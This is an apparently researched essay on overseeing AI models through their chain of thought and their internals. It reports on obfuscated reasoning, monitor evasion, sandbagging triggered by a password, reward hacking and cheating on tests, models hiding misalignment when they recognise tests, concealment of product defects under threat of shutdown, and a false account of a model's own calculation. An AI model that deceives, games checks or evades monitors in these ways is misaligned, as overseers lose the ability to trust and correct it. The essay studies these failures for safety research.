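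The other arises because the model writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning affects how the answer looks. Suppose the answer looks safe half the time after reasoning that openly plans something harmful, and 90% of the time after innocent-looking reasoning. If training rewards safe-looking answers, attempts with innocent-looking reasoning will score above average more often. Training then makes that style of reasoning more common, even though nobody has graded the reasoning.

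When training leads a model to obscure its reasoning, the reader loses the warning signs that would have appeared before a bad answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hadida and others in which training on outputs led models to obscure their reasoning even on tasks they had never seen.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, which identified the two routes, also reports that two countermeasures made models easier to monitor in two of three settings without reducing task performance. This result is encouraging, but the spillover weakens OpenAI's reason for hiding raw reasoning from users, because the company still has to train the model to give presentable answers, and that training can affect the reasoning too.

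### Rewards for brevity

Every token of reasoning costs money and makes the user wait, so developers have good reason to reward shorter reasoning. To measure what a reader loses when reasoning gets shorter, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a length penalty that depended on whether the answer was correct. After 200 training steps, its reasoning on a set of hard science questions had shrunk from about 71 sentences to 24.

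An AI judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, the two qualities that Emmons and colleagues had graded. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on the science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition maths. Cutting two thirds of the text lowered the score on the science questions by only about 8%, which suggests that much of the text removed was repetition or false starts.

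But these scores measure whether a reader can follow the route to an answer, not whether a monitor could detect misconduct. A programming agent's reasoning might include remarks that the tests look weak, or questions about whether anyone will check. The agent doesn't need these to produce a passing program, so a length penalty favors dropping them. The average score could stay high even if the sentences most useful to a monitor disappeared.

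### How well models can control their reasoning

A model may also be able to change its reasoning deliberately, an ability researchers call CoT controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply.

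All 13 models scored poorly, from 0.1% to 15.4%. They understood the instructions and often wrote that they were failing to follow them, but continued to fail. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The researchers also used a program to search for prompts that would raise scores further, but the improvement mostly disappeared when the type of instruction changed.

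Among the openly available models, larger ones had somewhat more control, although the advantage levelled off as size increased. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on maths reduced the score of OLMo-3, a small open model, by more than a factor of ten.

OpenAI took the low scores as good news, because a model that can't avoid a particular word on request probably can't hide a plan either. It acknowledged that the test measures how well a model follows instructions, while the real concern is a model that has its own reasons for evading a monitor. OpenAI also didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, so it proposed the test as an early warning and began publishing results with each new frontier model.

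OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports that Astra can control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These tests were artificial, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI can no longer rely on its models being unable to hide their reasoning.

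Other companies' models may have had this ability earlier. Cheng reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that weaker Gemini models also had more than OpenAI's models. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test didn't exist yet. Rauno Arike, who replied to Cheng, considers Gemini 3.1 Pro an outlier in several ways, so it may not be part of a steady trend.

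A model that can leave information out of its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to. A monitor can still catch such a model as long as the model has no reason to hide anything. As with reasoning that a model writes only out of habit, oversight then depends on the model's inclinations, which the monitor is supposed to check.

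### What pushes both abilities upwards

OpenAI examined the causes more systematically in November 2026. The researchers studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect their two proxies, no-CoT capability and controllability.

Better pretraining increases no-CoT capability. Pretraining is the text-prediction stage, and its product is the base model. Developers measure how well a base model predicts by its perplexity:

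perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N)/*N*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*_N are the probabilities the model gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next. If each probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Better prediction gives a lower perplexity, so if each probability is 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

Models that predict text better plausibly do more silent reasoning, because people often write down a conclusion without the working. A textbook may give only the answer to an exercise, and a chess book only the best move. To predict such text well, a model has to do some of the reasoning within its forward passes, without writing out the steps. Pretraining rewards this across trillions of tokens.

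Some changes to the architecture also increased no-CoT capability. Recurrent depth is the obvious candidate.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can increase controllability, according to the November study. It sharply reduced OLMo-3's score in the March result, but both findings may be right, because the March result came from one small model trained on maths, and the November study doesn't claim that reinforcement learning always increases controllability. Training that rewards close attention to detailed instructions might well teach a model to control its text, even if maths training doesn't.

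Training on text written by earlier models can also increase controllability. Developers use a lot of this text, partly because good human text is limited. The reason for the effect is less clear, but it may be that earlier models were told what style and content to use for much of the text, so a new model is trained on many examples of following such instructions.

Training text can also teach a model about its own monitors. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and others (2026) in which gpt-oss-120b learned from artificial documents to conceal product defects from customers. According to further documents, a monitor read the model's reasoning, and the model faced shutdown if the monitor caught it planning to conceal something. None of the documents showed disguised reasoning, and the training did not reward or penalize the chain of thought. After this training, the model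 denied defects in 55.6% of its replies about defective products, up from 0.7%, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials. A developer could therefore make a model harder to monitor through its choice of training documents alone.

OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. Both describe what a model could do, whereas monitorability depends on what it does and on who is reading. OpenAI had already acknowledged in March that a model with little control over its text can still be hard to monitor, because pressure on the reasoning can hide things even if the model has no general ability to control what it writes. The November study's forecast that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor is therefore an inference from the rise in these two abilities. The inference is reasonable, since Astra has more of both than its predecessor and is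 less monitorable.

### Should laboratories publish the link?

The perplexity result is the hardest to act on, because a company that stopped lowering perplexity would give up much of what makes new models better. It would give up much less by no longer penalizing reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently become models that can do more without written reasoning. draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship between its base models' perplexity and their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic has also published perplexity scores.

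If the relationship between perplexity and what a model can do silently were published, developers could use it before starting reinforcement learning, when they already know the model's perplexity. They could estimate how much the model will be able to do silently and prepare other kinds of monitoring in time. Outsiders could also look for models that do much more silently than expected from their perplexity, which would give them reason to ask about those models' architecture. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle that question for Astra.

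Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so figures from different companies can't be meaningfully compared unless they use the same text and adjust for differences in tokenization. The time horizons are also very uncertain, as the estimates for Astra showed. A correlation wouldn't establish that lower perplexity causes longer time horizons, since bigger models with more training tend to have both. This matters less for forecasting, as long as the relationship holds for the next model.

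### Leaving the reasoning alone

The simplest remedy is to leave the reasoning unscored. OpenAI has committed to keeping direct pressure off the reasoning of its frontier models, and Dragan and Popa give Google's accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes there. But a developer that follows this policy gives up the early gains that Baker and colleagues found from mild pressure, and has to keep the raw text away from users. It also needs checks on its own training software, since both companies broke the rule by accident.

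The policy also doesn't address the other pressures. Training on answers still affects the reasoning, as does text from other models, and better pretraining still lets the model do more without writing it down. A flawed reward can still produce cheating that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy for flawed rewards. A language model compares attempts that earned different scores and guesses what the reward favours. The researchers add this guess to the prompt during further training, so that the model being trained gets used to reasoning about the reward it is pursuing. This raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. One model, for example, began to write "We need to produce buggy solution". The method needs no prior knowledge of the flaw. But a developer who can correctly describe the flaw would usually do better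 to repair the reward, so the method makes most sense where a repair is impractical.

### Rewarding reasoning that is informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability directly. They don't reward a monitor's verdict, because that would teach the model what satisfies the monitor. They reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. The quantity they want to increase is the mutual information between the reasoning *Z* and the output *O*, given the prompt *X*:

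*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*)

*H* measures uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain a reader is about the output after seeing only the prompt, and the second is how uncertain they are after also reading the reasoning. The difference is how much the reasoning reduces that uncertainty.

To estimate it, the researchers let the model make *n* attempts at each prompt *x* and calculate how probable each output would have been after the reasoning from every attempt. The reward for attempt *i*, with reasoning *z*ᵢ and output *o*ᵢ, is

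*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log (average over *k* of *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a yes-or-no question, and one of them ends in "yes". After that attempt's own reasoning, "yes" has a probability of 0.8, and after the reasoning from each of the other three it has a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If "yes" had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward would be log 1 = 0, because the reasoning would add nothing to what the question already suggested.

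Two additions guard against obvious failures. All reasoning in the most informative quarter of a group gets the same reward, so training concentrates on improving the least informative text. Training also penalizes the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs than before. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless-looking phrases reliably predicted particular outputs but outsiders couldn't tell what they meant.

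Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative: the gpt-oss-120b model trained to be brief, a small Qwen model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor, and the model that had learned from documents to deny product defects.

| Degraded model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to be brief | Judge's score on science questions, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
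| Trained to evade a monitor | Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Trained to evade a monitor | Cheating programs that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Trained on documents about a monitor | Replies that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Trained on documents about a monitor | Denials that the monitor flags | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The brief model recovered 56% of its lost score on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. A simple reward for writing more did about as well here, so this is the weakest evidence for the method.

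The programming results are stronger. The number of cheats that escaped the monitor fell from about 85 to 17 per 100 programs, while the false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The share of programs that passed all the tests honestly rose from 11% to 49%. Rewarding length alone barely helped the monitor, which caught 3.9% of the cheats. Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor caught more cheating but raised false alarms on 20% of the programs without cheats.

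In the customer-service case, unflagged denials fell from about 34 to 2 in every 100 replies about a defective product. After the new training, the model disclosed the defect 75% of the time, so it was still less honest than at the start, when it did so 99% of the time.

Rewarding a model for informative text can also make it behave better. The researchers distinguish two ways a model can respond to this reward, which they call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model keeps its behaviour and describes it more openly, while in replacement it switches to behaviour that it already describes clearly. In the programming case, most of the improvement came from replacement, as the model switched to reasoning that already led to correct code. The objective doesn't favour either route, so better behaviour is a side effect that can't be relied on in other settings.

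The method also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor reading part of the reasoning became better at predicting whether the response would be unsafe. On HarmBench, one of the three sets, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 64% to 75%, even though the reasoning got shorter. Most of the gains remained when the researchers removed passages in which a model had copied its final answer into its reasoning.

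Scoring every output against every chain of thought takes extra computation, and would take much more for agents that work through many steps. On an ethics benchmark, the reasoning became roughly twice as long. Nobody yet knows whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model that tries to evade its monitors. The tests also used open models far less capable than Astra, and a model that can do more silently has to put less in the text.

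The reward also has a more basic limit, because reasoning can predict an answer without giving the motive for it. If a model picks answer B because a professor favours it, but writes a persuasive case for B on other grounds, its reasoning predicts the answer perfectly and can earn the full reward. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), showed that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, for example because the monitor may be unable to extract what the text contains. The method makes it harder for a model to write one thing and do another, but does much less to stop it from writing exactly what it will do and giving a false reason.

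## Why learned weights are hard to read

To catch a false reason, an overseer would have to compare the written reasoning with the computation that produced the answer. Four obstacles make the weights hard to read, even though developers have far more access to a model than neuroscientists have to a brain. Developers have every weight, can run the model as often as they like and can record every activation.

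### Four obstacles

One obstacle is size. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, as Hendrycks and Hiscott note in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Someone who looked at one weight per second would need 32 years for the first billion. But size alone would only make the work slow, because if every part of the network had one job, researchers could divide the parts among themselves or have AI models label them.

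A neuron, a unit in a layer that takes in many numbers and puts out one, rarely has a single function. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) recounts how researchers found neurons in image models that responded to cars, and saw that these drew on other neurons that responded to wheels. Some of the same researchers later studied language models at Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, and found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

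A single computation also runs through many layers. A result can feed the next layer or a much later one, and several routes to the same answer often run in parallel. Researchers usually find out what a part does by disabling it and seeing what changes. But later layers sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair, so an important part can look useless.

The last obstacle is that nobody can confirm that an interpretation is right. Nobody designed the model's mechanisms, so there is no known correct answer to check it against. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to share a clear pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of sentences.

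Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made similar mistakes even with addition. Judging from examples of text, they thought that one unit stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could correct this because they could test the unit on every sum in the range they studied, whereas no comparable list of every case exists for refusal or deception.

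### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to many concepts is superposition, in which a network packs many concepts into the same numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how it can arise in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in German, though they admit the term is hard to define. They trained tiny networks on artificial features, so they knew in advance what the features were. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five.

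A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature has a direction, and an active feature moves the point that way. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction. When all five features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon.

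The features then interfere with each other. If one feature is active with strength 1, it reads as 1 along its own direction. Its two neighbours each read as cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the two features on the far side each read as cos 144° ≈ −0.81, although all four are inactive. The network can remove this interference by subtracting a small constant from every reading and setting negative results to zero. That leaves only the active feature, and the network can lengthen the directions to compensate for the subtraction.

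This fails when features are active at the same time. If two features that aren't neighbours are both active, for example, each reads as 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads as 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network recovers the wrong one. But in one of the experiments each feature was active only 5% of the time. If features are independent, two or more of the five are then active together in only about 2% of cases, and the network does better by storing all five and accepting occasional mistakes.

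Real models have many more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically interfere by only about 1/√4,000 ≈ 0.016, so the space can hold far more features than it has dimensions. Many features are also very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. They expect that developers could train models without superposition, but that these models would perform much worse. Their demonstration covers only toy networks, and the evidence that large models work the same way is indirect.

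### Sparse autoencoders

If a list of activations is the sum of a few feature directions, researchers may be able to recover those directions by studying many such lists. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. In its standard form it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Here *x* is the model's list of activations, *f* is a much longer list of feature strengths, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from those features. *W*ₑ, *W*_d, *bₑ* and *b*_d are the autoencoder's own weights. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

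loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding *x*. The second penalizes the total strength of the features used, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The pentagon shows why the second term helps. A point one unit along the first feature's direction can come from that feature at strength 1, or from its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each. Both descriptions reconstruct the point exactly, but their total strengths are 1 and 3.24, so the penalty is lower for the true one.

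The penalty can also favour a false description. When two features that aren't neighbours are active, their sum points exactly in the direction of the feature between them, with strength 0.62. An autoencoder would attribute the point to that inactive feature, with no error and a penalty of 0.62λ instead of 2λ. Such exact coincidences are unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but the example shows that a low loss doesn't prove the autoencoder has found the features the model uses. In a toy network, researchers can see the mistake because they chose which features were active.

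After training an autoencoder, researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, often with the help of another AI model. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would make the 30 million at most 3% of the total. Features can also affect what a model does. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

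### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features doesn't show how they produced an answer. To find the connections between them, Ameisen and colleagues developed circuit tracing:

1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads what goes into a layer's neurons and predicts what comes out, using only a few features at a time. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and to all later ones.
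2. They substitute these features for the model's neurons, which gives a replacement model with more understandable parts.
3. For one prompt, they add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes". They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. On that prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
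4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the earlier feature's strength and *w* is the total weight of the connections between the two.
5. They remove the parts with the least influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain, so researchers group related features by hand.
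6. They test the resulting explanation by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could do this by memorizing the connection between the two cities or by first identifying the state as Texas. The trace showed both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and there was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

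The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and added California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used the Texas step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not lead it to name California's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Outsiders can try their method on openly available models, using software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

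### What the tools miss

The best replacement for a small 18-layer model, without the corrections for a particular prompt, predicted the same next token as the original only half the time on a test that left out easy tokens. The error nodes close the gap, but nobody can interpret them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its cause. This limitation is serious for oversight because someone trying to misuse a model may well write unusual prompts.

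Copying the attention pattern leaves another gap in the trace. The model picked option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The trace showed features that marked B as the correct option, but not how the model recognized it as correct.

The same gap appeared when Lindsey and colleagues caught the model giving a false account of its reasoning. A user had suggested an answer to a maths problem that required the cosine of a large number. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a number that would fit. An overseer would want to compare text and computation in this way. However, the trace couldn't show why the model had used the hint, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

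Features can also be too specific to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Matching the model's output also doesn't guarantee that the replacement works in the same way. When the researchers changed a feature, they could predict the effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers.

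In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that weren't in the training data. A simple probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar tricks.

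Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the raw activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded relevant information. Its features helped the researchers notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could reveal such differences about as well.

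Autoencoder features may still be meaningful despite these results. A probe learns from labelled examples of what it should find, while an autoencoder gets no labels and could find something nobody had thought to look for. But researchers who already know what they are looking for may do better without an autoencoder.

### Google DeepMind's change of programme

Smith and colleagues responded by giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had dropped the larger goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks, for reasons it set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed with the progress of this work, including its own, and saw no sign that the reconstruction errors would go away. Most existing methods also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as how agents work through long chains of thought.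 A complete mechanistic account of such an agent would have to cover thousands of forward passes, the tokens sampled between them and the results of every tool call.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda presented the new programme. Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on current models that gives measurable feedback, and try the simplest methods first, such as reading the chain of thought. When a Gemini model appeared to resist being shut down, the team read its reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. Once the team made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. Because the reasoning was readable, the team did not need to study the model's internals.

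The team's main example of useful work on internals comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but it was also good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this recognition by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had only a rough understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

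Critics worry that the new programme will reward useful tricks over understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that such tests favour whatever scores higher than simpler methods, which may have little to do with how a model works. A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, around their uses. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several. Their stronger argument comes from their own work on autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They judged progress largely by error scores, which were hard to interpret, and learned far more from practical tests about whether autoencoders were useful.

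### What opacity prevents

Because developers cannot read a model's weights, they cannot certify that it has no harmful aim or hidden trigger. Suppose a model writes sound code unless a particular five-token phrase appears in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 8 × 10²⁵ possible phrases, so testing them all is impossible. Someone who could read the weights might find the mechanism without knowing the phrase. Today's tools would probably miss it if they had learned their features from text without the phrase.

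Elhage and colleagues argue that ruling out a behaviour would require a nearly complete list of the model's features. Even a complete list wouldn't be enough. A model needs some representation of deception to understand a novel or recognize a scam, so finding one doesn't show that the model deceives. The developer would also have to show that this representation never leads the model itself to act harmfully.

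Finding a planted aim is easier. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about doing so. Features connected with those flaws were active in all 100 short dialogues they tried. One telltale behaviour was adding a verse about the poem the model had just written, and suppressing such features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. But these researchers knew the aim in advance. Several teams that didn't know the aim also found it, some with interpretability tools. The DeepMind team points out that those teams had data containing obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

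Developers also cannot predict from the weights what a model will do in a new situation. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that this may remain true even with excellent tools, because the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the same environment. If so, reading the weights would be little more efficient than testing the model. But overseers often need a much coarser prediction, such as whether an agent will ever copy its own weights to another computer. The essay acknowledges that rougher models of a system may predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

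Developers also can't confirm that training has removed a trait, because a trait that no longer shows in tests may still be present. For example, a developer who relied on the tests of Sonnet 4.5 would have concluded that its misaligned behaviour was gone, when the model had only stopped showing it because it recognized the tests. The 8% rate might be partly an artefact, since the subtracted direction could have included something that encouraged good behaviour in general. The DeepMind team doubts this but takes the possibility seriously. Even if the rate had stayed at zero, the trait might still have been there, suppressed by something the researchers hadn't thought to subtract. Penalizing incriminating reasoning creates a similar problem, because fewer alerts can mean either that the model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

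### Whether full understanding is attainable

Amodei thinks researchers can understand models well enough to solve these problems, but that they have little time. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would very likely reveal deception, power-seeking and other faults. In April 2025 he thought this was very likely to exist within five to ten years, but that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls to gain time. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

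Hendrycks and Hiscott think the goal itself is mistaken. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. If a few paragraphs could explain a model that fills terabytes, they argue, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also call the returns on more than a decade of work "roughly nonexistent".

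The argument from size is strong against attempts to summarize a whole model, but weaker against explanations of one behaviour, such as the Dallas trace, which don't need to describe the rest of the network. An explanation also needn't fit in a person's memory if software can search and check it. The Sacramento test is a real finding about how a model reached an answer, though a modest one for a decade's work. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation to work with patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual circuits, since subtracting a direction is that kind of method.

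Researchers also disagree about whether a complete explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They hold that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, even with no known correct explanation to compare it with. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model has one true set of concepts. The DeepMind team later took a position in between, expecting networks to have some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance.

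If that is right, it matters a great deal which part contains deception. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, guesses that it is in the clear part but says he can't be sure. His main argument is that interpretability, like testing behaviour, isn't reliable enough to rule out deception. Its tools miss things, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that they miss more. He therefore rejects the common view, which he once held, that only a model's internals can be trusted because a deceptive model can fake its behaviour. He doesn't expect either approach to be highly reliable for AI far more capable than people, except perhaps after breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, whose effects he feels unable to predict.

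One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything harmful in the rest. This would give them a safe system without a complete explanation, provided the understood part was still capable. Another reader replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covered. Nanda added that parts that make sense individually could still combine in unexpected ways.

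Partial understanding is enough for some decisions, as Smith and colleagues and the DeepMind team both argue. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim. An inspection of the model's internals would find such an aim 30% of the time if it exists, and raise a false alarm 1% of the time if it doesn't. If the inspection finds something, the probability rises to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.009), or about 77%, which is enough reason to delay a release. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.891), or about 7%. The inspection would have to catch more than 99% of harmful aims for a clean result to bring the probability below 0.1%, and nobody can measure its detection rate without a set of models whose real aims are already known.

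## What can be learned from a model's internal activity

An overseer often needs only a narrow fact about a model, such as whether it thinks it is being tested or knows that something it has just written is false, and doesn't have to rule out every possible harmful aim. If the model's behaviour depends on such a fact, its activations must represent that fact somewhere, even when the model writes nothing about it. Tools that look for particular facts can therefore be useful long before anyone can explain the weights.

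### Probes

A probe takes the list of activations *h* that a model computes at one layer for one token, and calculates

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant added to that sum. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the property is present. A total of 2 gives about 0.88 and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Researchers choose *w* and *b* to fit examples they have labelled, without changing the model's weights. A probe adds almost no computation to running the model.

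Labeled examples are harder to get for deception than for harmful requests. Researchers can collect harmful and harmless requests fairly easily, and the simple probe that Smith and colleagues trained on them was nearly perfect, even when requests were disguised in unfamiliar ways. Nobody can easily collect real lies from a model, because that would require already knowing what the model believes and intends. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) instead told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it a true or false one-line statement, and trained their probe to distinguish the activations from the two roles. They hoped the same difference would appear when a model deceives on its own account.

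The probes had some success when Taylor and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tried them on a model called Cedar. Other members of the project had trained Cedar to sandbag unless its prompt contained a password. Its deception scores were high on many tasks, both at a middle layer and at the last one. They were lower when the researchers supplied the password, and not only because Cedar then got more answers right. The one confusing result came from noughts and crosses, where the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

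The other models in the study show how probes fail outside their training data. Baobab didn't sandbag, but its makers had trained it to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probe. Oak did sandbag, but its last-layer probe gave no higher scores when Oak was sandbagging than when it had its password. The investigators caught this failure by telling Oak to underperform and seeing that the score didn't rise. Maple was innocent but looked deceptive because the investigators had set their baseline with a small collection of ordinary conversations. It no longer did when they used a larger and more varied collection. A probe gives a score for any input, so investigators can't tell these mistakes from correct results without further checks.

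### Asking questions of activations

A probe can answer only the question its labels define, but an activation oracle takes activations together with a question in ordinary language and writes an answer. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, further trained to receive activations in place of tokens in its prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training such copies on a wide mix of tasks: answering questions about conversations where the researchers know the answer, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the text just before or after the point the activations came from. The researchers hope that an oracle with enough practice will also answer questions unlike any in its training.

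*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes giving an oracle activations from three depths of a model and asking it, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, in case the oracle favours the option that comes last.

However, an oracle is a language model, and language models are good at guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Such an answer may well be right, but it reveals nothing about what the model was computing, because an ordinary monitor could have given the same answer by reading the transcript. The paper proposes several improvements, including better practice conversations and using activations from several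 layers and tokens at once.

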